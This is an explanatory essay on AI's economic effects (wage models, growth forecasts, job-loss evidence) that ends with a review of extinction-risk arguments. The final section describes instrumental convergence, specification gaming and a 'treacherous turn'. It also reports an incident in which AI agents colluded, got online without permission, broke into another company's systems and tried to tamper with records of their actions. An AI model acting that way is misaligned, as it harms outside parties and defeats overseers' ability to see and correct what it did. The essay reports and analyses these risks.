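| 100 | None remain | 5 | 1 | 4 |

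Automation has two opposing effects on the wage. Output rises, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable (the productivity effect). But workers crowd into fewer tasks, so each extra worker there adds less (the displacement effect). The productivity effect is stronger at first because many machines were idle. The two effects cancel out when machines can do between 50 and 60 tasks, and after that the displacement effect is stronger. Once machines can do 80 tasks, workers are no scarcer than machines and earn the same as a machine.

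### When the tasks run out

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that wages rise and then fall as machines become able to do more tasks, whenever the amounts of capital and labour are fixed and the tasks complement each other. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2, wages climb faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of the tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%. After decades of rising pay, workers in that economy could wrongly expect further automation to keep raising their wages.

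In reality, people also save and build more machines, which makes human work scarcer relative to machines and raises wages. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit on what machines can do rises exponentially. Their tasks are small mental steps rather than jobs. A new occupation such as writing prompts for AI mostly recombines steps that people already performed, so new occupations aren't enough to keep wages up, despite the common argument that technology always creates new jobs.

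The long-run result depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity. If it does, machines eventually reach it. The table's 20-year and 5-year figures come from a guess about AGI that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | Wages in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow by roughly 2% a year |
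| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some stay out of reach | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With Korinek and Suh's settings, wages collapse to a little over a third of their starting level and stay there while output grows by 18% a year. That growth rate depends on an assumption about saving. Once machines do everything, people in the simulation save 56% of output, compared with about 22% at the start. If they saved only 20%, they would just replace the machines that wear out, and the economy wouldn't grow.

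The speed of automation affects wages even if machines can never do some tasks. Suppose machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year. With the same settings, wages grow at twice that percentage as long as it is below 9%, so if machines take over 5% a year, wages grow 10% a year. Between 9% and 18%, people can't build machines fast enough to keep up with automation, and faster automation slows wage growth. Above 18%, wages collapse, as they do when the tasks run out.

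There are good arguments for and against a limit on how complex human work can be. A brain has finite computing power, which suggests that there is a limit. On the other hand, people may decide to reserve some jobs for humans even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages would keep growing. A government could also slow automation, and in the baseline AGI scenario a slowdown from year 14 prevents wages from collapsing. Little output is lost at first, but society eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

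Wages could also recover after full automation if AI speeds up research. Workers would still earn only what a machine earns, but better technology would raise the earnings of both.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from an economy that knows how to do every kind of work with computers, and asks what people will earn as computing becomes abundant. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. His main result is that wages converge to a simple limit:

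Highest possible wage = price of computing × computing needed to replace the worker

No firm will pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. But a firm that uses chips for bookkeeping can't use them for drug research, so a bookkeeper who saves computing time is still worth paying.

Suppose a bookkeeper called Nora earns $40 an hour. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the price of a leading AI chip at about $30,000 and three years of electricity for it at another $30,000, which together come to about $2.30 an hour. Suppose also that it takes 40 such chips to replace Nora, and that the cost of running them halves every two and a half years.

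| Years from now | Cost of replacing an hour of Nora's work | Nora's hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $91 | $40 |
| 2.5 | $46 | $40 |
| 5 | $23 | $23 |
| 7.5 | $11 | $11 |

Nora's pay doesn't change for about three years after AI becomes able to do her job. After that, every fall in the price of computing lowers her wage, although she works as well as before. Her wage stops falling when the price of computing does. If firms can always earn 50 cents from an hour of chip time by using it for something else, nobody will sell it for less, and Nora's wage settles at $20. Better software could still lower it by reducing the number of chips needed to do her job.

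Restrepo expects computers to take over all "bottleneck" work, meaning work without which growth would stop, such as producing food and energy. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as hospitality, crafts or live performance. Their wages would still be limited, because firms would automate that work too if wages rose above the cost of replacing them.

Total wages therefore stop growing while computing and output continue to grow, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo's figures suggest that this point is still some way off. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 or more, so eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match the brains in about 16 years. Ten years later, the brains would account for a thousandth of their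 combined capacity.

### Do workers gain or lose?

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before any automation. If a small group of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before automation, they would produce what they earned then. A competitive economy already employs everyone where they add the most, so the move can't raise total output. They must therefore have been earning at least that much outside the zone.

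This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's, though the two seem to conflict. In the economy with 100 tasks, the wage is 1 both before any automation and after full automation, so workers end up no worse off than when they started, but they earn about 60% less than at the peak. Restrepo compares a world with AGI to a world with no computing at all, whereas today's workers already benefit from machines that do part of the work.

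Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in *Discussion*, a published reply, and call the gains to workers "much less assured". They point to evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument also requires that nothing except computing and human skill is scarce. If people in the zone without AI had to outbid data centres for land and energy, they couldn't live as they used to.

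### How people can become poor in a rich economy

Human-level AI could cause hardship even if production doesn't fall. Suppose machines can do all 100 tasks in the example economy, and the number of machines keeps growing.

| Machines | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income | Tax on machine income that restores the peak wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 41 | 1 | 2.4% | 4% |
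| 40,000 | 401 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Output per worker grows eightyfold but the wage stays the same, because an extra worker adds no more output than an extra machine. If each worker owned 40 of the 4,000 machines, everyone would have an income of 41. If a few people owned them all, everyone else would have an income of 1, less than half of what they earned at the peak. They could be even worse off if the owners bid up the price of things that machines can't make more of, such as land for housing.

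The last column shows how large a transfer would bring every worker back to the peak wage of about 2.6. Once there are 4,000 machines, a 4% tax on their income is enough, if the tax doesn't discourage people from building them. Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a universal income or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the income from it. The economy could easily afford this in the long run, but someone has to decide to do it. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power, and then workers couldn't count on receiving a share.

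A fast transition makes hardship more likely because the tax needed is highest at the beginning, when machines have just displaced workers and their number hasn't yet grown. The speed depends partly on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate each task gradually as the price of computing falls, and workers have time to move. The change is sudden if firms have plenty of computing and lack only a better algorithm. If engineers had learned to automate bookkeeping only when 40 chips already cost $11 an hour, Nora's wage would have dropped from $40 to $11 at once.

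There is reason to expect the slower version in some fields. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of visual tasks that computers could already do, such as inspecting products. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

### The argument for explosive growth

Whether there will soon be enough to share depends on how fast the number of machines can grow. Unlike the human population, the number of machine workers can grow whenever the economy gets richer, because firms can spend part of their output on more machines, which then produce more output to pay for still more. Erdil and Besiroglu, who reviewed this argument while at Epoch AI, define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, a rate that doubles the economy in under three years.

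They calculate that this could happen even with no new technology. If people invest 20% of output, growth passes 30% when a machine that can replace an average worker costs less than about $15,000. They estimate that the computing would also cost about $15,000, assuming that software as efficient as the brain would need 10^15 operations a second. If it needed ten times as many, explosive growth would be unlikely at 2023 prices. The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

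The case is stronger if machines also do research. Doubling the number of machines doubles output, and doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%, on an estimate that already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Doubling both therefore multiplies output by 2.5, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Suppose an economy starts out growing by 2% a year and its growth rate rises in proportion to output. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next takes 12.5, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, so the formula gives infinite output in year 50. Output can't be infinite, so some physical limit must stop the process before then.

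Machines also do research in Restrepo's model, but growth is fast but steady because he assumes that computing grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. This assumption removes the feedback that drives explosive growth in other models. Thompson and colleagues recommend that future models derive the supply of computing instead of assuming it.

### The slowest tasks

Aghion and colleagues agree that full automation can produce explosive growth in a model, but they doubt that it would in the real economy. Their main objection is that output is limited by essential tasks that are hard to improve, however good machines become at the others. In an economy with 100 tasks and one worker on each, if machines became infinitely good at 50 tasks and nothing else changed, output would only double.

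The effect is related to Baumol's cost disease. As some industries become more productive, their products get cheaper, and the industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War without any acceleration in economic growth. Power stations have improved only modestly over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. Research could also include tasks that improve slowly, since if the easy discoveries are running out, a better researcher doesn't change how many are left.

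Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how strong this constraint is. They suppose that AI does the work behind a third of the economy, roughly all the mental labour, with infinite productivity. With an elasticity of 0.3, their preferred value, total output rises by only 18%. It rises by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, and more than triples with 0.75.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the people and equipment no longer needed for the automated tasks can move to the slow ones. Suppose machines become infinitely good at 90 of the 100 tasks. If the workers on the other 10 get no help, output rises tenfold, but if all 100 workers move to those tasks, it rises a hundredfold. Jones and Tonetti's 18% gain leaves out such moves, though the larger model in their paper includes them. If the freed third of the economy's resources could all move, the gain would be nearly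 80%.

This is a good reply to the claim that a few slow tasks must keep the gains small. Even with an elasticity of 0.3, automating 90% of tasks and moving everyone to the rest would raise output about 27-fold. It is less convincing as an argument for explosive growth, because the 27-fold rise would have to happen within about 12 years for growth to exceed 30% a year. Accountants can't all become electricians or nurses in that time, and firms need years to build the machines. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays are possible. They also point out that machines will not be infinitely productive, and estimate that all the computing hardware of 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

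Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon machines will take over the last tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to the weight economists give to bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last slow tasks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

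If the bottleneck is human labour, slow tasks benefit workers. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that although computers are everywhere, business spending on computer equipment and software peaks at around 4% of the economy, because very cheap machines take only a small share of what people spend. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the share of tasks that machines do approaches but never reaches 100%, and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income. In the economy with 10 human tasks left and infinitely productive machines, workers would receive all the income, and their wage would be 100. Once machines could do those 10 tasks too, the wage would fall to what a machine earns.

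If the bottleneck is a resource such as land or minerals, its owners gain instead. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages grew forever. When they added a scarce material that receives 10% of all income, wages peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers earned no more than machines, even though there were still tasks that only people could do.

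## Forecasts of growth, jobs and inequality

In economic models, wages can rise or collapse depending on the assumptions. Forecasters of growth or job losses must choose particular assumptions and commit to a number. Two older estimates, one alarming and one reassuring, are still widely quoted, and both depend heavily on a few uncertain inputs.

### The 47% estimate

Frey and Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47% of American workers had jobs at high risk of automation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations they felt sure about, marking each 1 if computers could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They took nine scores for each occupation, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, from a US government database. An algorithm learned how the scores related to the labels and gave each of 702 occupations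 a probability of automation. They counted any probability above 70% as high risk.

In tests where the algorithm trained on half of the 70 occupations, it gave a job marked 1 a higher probability than a job marked 0 about 89% of the time. This shows only that the researchers had judged consistently. If they were wrong about what computers would be able to do, the algorithm extended their mistake to the other 632 occupations. Lowering the cut-off from 70% to 30% would also have raised the headline figure to 66%, because another 19% of workers had jobs with probabilities in that range.

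Frey and Osborne's 47% is the share of jobs they considered potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", so roughly by 2023 to 2033. They did not try to predict total employment, though people often quote the figure as a forecast of job losses.

Their ranking of jobs has held up better than one might expect. OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* covers 21 countries over about a decade and defines risk similarly. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and by 18% in low-risk ones, and total employment grew in every country. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared the original American scores with changes in employment and wages from 2019 to 2024. Employment did worse in high-risk and medium-risk occupations than in low-risk ones, though wages rose in all three groups.

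The reasoning behind the ranking has held up poorly. Frey and Osborne expected work that needs creative or social intelligence to stay safe from automation for a decade or two, and the jobs of drivers, clerks and factory workers to be automated first. Frey (2023) explains that chatbots were so poor at the time that jobs requiring human-level social intelligence seemed safe. AI now writes most of the code at some software companies. Yet Broady and colleagues report that the occupations where people get the most use out of Microsoft's AI assistant, such as writing and programming, still grew overall between 2019 and 2024.

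### Acemoglu's multiplication

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much calmer conclusion in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 1% over ten years. His formula has two inputs:

Productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

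For the first input, Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and assumed that using it would pay for itself within ten years in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. For the second, he averaged experiments in which AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

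| | Tasks AI can help with | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Twice the cost saving | 20% | 23% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| Every such task worth automating | 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI can also help with half of all tasks | 50% | 100% | 14.4% | 7.2% |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the share of tasks matters most because it could be furthest from the truth. It could grow more than twentyfold, from 4.6% to 100%, and its low value is why Acemoglu's estimate is so small. The cost saving couldn't even quadruple, because AI would then save more than the whole cost of labour. The 23% is also an unreliable figure for AI in general, since it comes from a study of computer vision.

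Other economists have made similar calculations with larger inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two factors and estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The estimates vary with how many tasks firms can profitably automate and how fast they adopt the technology.

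*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the formula leaves out research. If AI makes scientists more productive, it could raise the growth rate itself, perhaps doubling it, and the gains from cheaper customer service would then be minor by comparison. This is a fair criticism, and AI's recent results in mathematics have strengthened it since 2024, though a discovery can take more than ten years to affect output. Acemoglu, however, was estimating the effect of AI roughly as it stood in 2024. His formula works for small changes and doesn't apply to machines that do every job.

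### What economists now expect

Karger and colleagues put the question to four groups between October 2025 and February 2026. After eligibility checks, they had answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished it, and only two of the economists came from the group of prominent figures, such as Nobel laureates, that they had hoped to include.

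Participants first forecast what they expected overall, then what they would expect under each of three levels of AI progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it can do nearly all of those that take five days. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as a person would. This last level comes close to several definitions of human-level AI. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

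The table gives median forecasts for the United States in 2050. The recent figures date from 2023 to 2025.

| | Recent figure | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid progress | AI experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
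| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Superforecasters mostly gave forecasts close to the economists'. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected 4% growth and 54.6% of adults in the labour force, but only 75% of the wealth in the hands of the richest tenth.

The unemployment row leaves out most of the lost work, because people who give up looking for a job leave the labour force and no longer count as unemployed. Together, the two rows show that about 60 in 100 American adults have a job today. The economists' medians imply about 55 in 2050 overall and 52 with rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid case. They took the gap between the forecasts for slow and rapid progress, which is 4.2 percentage points of 270 million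 adults, or 11 million people, and rounded it down. The rest of the decline is mostly due to an ageing population.

Economists expect the typical household to gain only modestly from rapid AI progress. With rapid progress, their growth forecasts imply an economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast, while median household income would be only 7% higher. Most of the extra output would therefore not go to typical households, which is consistent with their forecasts for wealth and for workers' share of output.

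Surprisingly, economists expect rapid AI progress to hit manual jobs harder than office jobs. In that scenario, they expect skilled trades and industrial work to shrink from about 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while business and analytical jobs stay at about 20%. Care and service work would grow from about 46% to 57%. Their forecasts of which occupations would grow by 2030 were also unrelated to a standard measure of how much language models can help with each job. The economists may have good reasons, since the rapid scenario includes robots. But some also seem to have assumed that the long decline of factory work would continue, and to have given little thought to what AI is good at.

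### Why rapid progress changes so little

Growth of 3.5% is far below the 30% that counts as explosive, even though the rapid scenario describes machines that outdo people at most work. The economists most often explained this by delay, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips.

The median forecasts were highly uncertain. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists' pooled answers imply a roughly one in seven chance that less than 45% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050, and a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%. A government that planned only for the median would ignore some extreme outcomes that economists take seriously.

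Karger and colleagues concluded that people disagree about the economic future mainly because they expect AI to have different effects, rather than because they expect different levels of AI progress. About 84% of the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress, and 0.3% from disagreement about how likely each level was. The economist Tom Cunningham had earlier argued that differing expectations about AI progress were the main source of disagreement.

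That last figure is less informative than it seems. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress raises growth by about one percentage point, moving from 7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by only about 0.1 points. For someone who thinks rapid progress would raise growth to 30%, the same move adds more than 3.5 points. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress therefore hardly affects this group's growth forecasts, because nearly everyone in the group expects even very capable AI to have modest effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations, and that displaying historical data prominently in the survey may have pulled answers towards historical values. Respondents could also have imagined quite different machines when they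 read the word "rapid".

AI has progressed quickly since the survey closed. METR's 50% time horizon reached about a week in November 2026, so at least in software, AI is already much of the way to the moderate scenario with four years left. This progress may not change the economic forecasts much. LEAP panel members who answered in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than this study's participants did, but they made nearly the same economic forecasts.

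The groups differed more over policy. About 72% of the economists supported paying for displaced workers to retrain, which they thought would bring an extra 1% of adults into the labour force by 2030 if progress is rapid. Only 14% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month was less divisive, with 37% of the economists and 48% of the public supporting it.

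### Junior hiring

If AI does the simple parts of office work first, it should affect new graduates before other workers. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel what share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies would have at most a year's experience. The share had been 15% in 2019 and 2023 and had since dropped to 7%. The median expert expected it to stay close to that level, reaching 7.8% by 2040, while the median superforecaster expected 10%. Some panel members attributed the drop to AI and others to the wider economy.

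Studies of young workers are also divided. As Karger and colleagues recount, Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not closely linked to firms' adoption of AI. If AI were replacing these workers, one would expect the firms that use it to cut the most. Something else, such as a general drop in demand for certain skills, may explain at least part of the decline.

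### Warnings from company leaders

The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Other executives were less specific. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear, and Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase said AI "will eliminate jobs".

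Amodei's forecast has changed as people have repeated it. The headline of Ishtiaque (2026), *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, leaves out "entry-level", though the article's summary includes it and uses "disrupt" instead of "wipe out". Three weeks later, Puri (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* only that AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs. The difference between half and "some" is large, and it may come from the journalists rather than from Amodei.

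According to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), Amodei wrote in a June 2026 policy essay that AI may well cause large and lasting job losses even if governments try to limit the harm, because replacing human thinking may be inherent in how the technology works. He proposed wage insurance and tax breaks for firms that keep their staff, followed by a basic income if demand for human work falls permanently. In September, Anthropic published three scenarios for the American job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that up to a fifth of white-collar jobs could disappear within four years. This would match Amodei's original forecast if two in five white-collar jobs were entry-level.

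Amodei's two numbers are hard to reconcile. If half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, those jobs would have to make up 12% of the labour force to raise unemployment from 4% to 10%, and 32% to raise it to 20%. Business and analytical jobs at every level make up only about 20% in the study by Karger and colleagues. A broader definition of white-collar work would include more people, but unemployment of 20% would probably also require heavy losses in other kinds of work.

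Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026). Amodei's own claim is much smaller than that. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. He was describing the present, so his finding does not refute Amodei's prediction about the next few years, although *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats it as a refutation.

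All these executives have a commercial interest in what they predict, since a frightening forecast makes a product sound powerful and a reassuring one suits a company that wants customers, investors and light regulation. A stronger reason to doubt Amodei's forecast is that independent groups expect far less unemployment. The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 5%, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. Amodei's forecast also runs to 2030, so both can soon be checked against the actual rate.

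### The evidence up to late 2026

So far the American labour market looks much closer to the economists' forecast. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). For the rate to reach 10%, about 10 million more people would have to be unemployed. Hiring had stalled, however, which hurts people looking for a first job long before mass unemployment appears.

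Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). This is about 5,000 a month in a labour force of nearly 170 million. The bank also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. These jobs don't simply cancel out the layoffs, because builders move on when a data centre is finished and a laid-off designer is unlikely to become an electrician.

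The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI to escape bad publicity. The count also leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire. And a layoff can be due to AI even if AI doesn't take over the work. Broady and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which suggested that technology companies were cutting jobs partly to free up money for AI. Such cuts reflect how much companies are spending on AI and are very weak evidence about whether it can replace their staff.

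Call centres are a better test, because chatbots can already answer customers' questions fairly well. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. But the industry association in the Philippines says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, so some of the work may have moved. Even if AI caused the entire global decline, 5% in almost three years is slow for a job this exposed to AI, which supports the economists' argument about delay.

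This evidence is a poor guide to the effects of human-level AI. Low unemployment shows that today's AI isn't displacing people faster than they can find other work. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call centre workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. An AI that could do any desk job could do those jobs too.

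## How the case for extinction is built and attacked

The usual argument that AI could destroy humanity combines a claim about how capable AI will become with claims about what it will try to do. Good made the claim about capability in 1965, and Bostrom developed most of the rest between 2012 and 2014. Later writers have tried to assign the argument a probability, reach its conclusion in other ways, or show that it fails.

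### The classic argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In a passage that Walsh quotes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he described the first such machine as "the last invention that man need ever make". (He added a condition, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it.)

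Like Chalmers's argument, Good's works only if the gains stay large for many generations. It also fails if something else that research depends on, such as slow experiments, holds up the process for long.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If so, very intelligent machines wouldn't necessarily be kind, and an intelligence explosion could be dangerous. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing, but it won't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even if it learns exactly what people mean by "good".

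The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Carlsmith, who credits Chalmers with the point, notes that intelligence and certain goals could still go together in practice. So the thesis is a reply to people who think intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but it is no reason to expect bad goals.

Bostrom also argued that most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, which he called instrumental convergence. For example, an AI with the goal of keeping a city's trains on time for the next ten years will fail if somebody switches it off, and it will do better with more money, computers and influence over the railway. But this reasoning applies only to a system that makes plans, pursues distant results and understands that people could stop it. A program that only has to choose its next chess move has no use for money. The system must also expect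 its bid for power to work, since a failed one could get it shut down.

The remaining difficulty is giving a system the intended goals. Developers mostly reward behaviour they can measure, and the system may learn something that only resembles what they wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes specification gaming, in which a system technically satisfies its instructions but violates their intention, and a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training but shows different priorities once it is in use and capable enough. Such failures could lead to extinction only if the wrong goals survive testing and people are an obstacle to them.

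There is now plenty of evidence for the milder problem. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In one incident, agents were supposed to take security tests separately, but they worked together, got onto the internet without permission, broke into another company's systems and tried to tamper with records of their actions. They sought access that nobody had given them, as instrumental convergence would predict. But the incident is weak evidence of lasting ambitions, and people did find out what the agents had done.

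Bostrom connected these claims through the speed at which AI improves. If an intelligence explosion takes days or months, one project could get so far ahead that nobody could correct its AI's goals or resist the AI. A slower process would give rivals time to catch up and governments time to react.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith wanted an argument that didn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on a single dominant AI. He considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He then gave six premises about what will happen by 2070 and assigned each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

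| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
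| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was unsure about premise 3 because a system only has to behave acceptably in the situations it meets, even if its goals are imperfect, and developers have strong reasons not to release one that fails their tests. But competition could push the least careful companies to take the risk, and a system might deceive its testers.

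Premise 5 is a big jump from premise 4. A trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and the pandemic didn't make humanity lose control of its future. But a world that had let AI do a trillion dollars of damage would probably not have the problem under control.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had warned that his numbers were unstable, and that his central estimate had varied between about 1% and 10%, partly "depending on my mood". When he tried low and high values for every premise, he got results from about 1% to about 40%.

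Much smaller adjustments can still change the result greatly. In the table, an invented sceptic and an invented worrier each stay within 15 percentage points of Carlsmith on every premise. The last column gives rough estimates by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), from *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

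| Premise | Sceptic | Carlsmith | Worrier | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| 2. Incentives | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 30% | 40% | 55% | 90% |
| 4. Great damage | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 30% | 40% | 55% | 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Result | 1.6% | 5% | 16% | 69% |

The worrier's result is ten times the sceptic's, although they never differ by more than 30 percentage points on a premise, because small differences in the same direction compound when the probabilities are multiplied.

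AI's rapid progress since 2021 mainly affects premises 1 and 2. Even if both were certain, Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four premises would multiply to only about 10%, so earlier dates for powerful AI can't directly do much more than double his first estimate. They could raise it further indirectly, by leaving less time to learn how to make these systems safe.

### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

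The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this style of reasoning the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". His example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and put the overall chance at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, this reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Passing the early stages was evidence that Trump was a strong candidate, so the probabilities for the later stages should have been higher.

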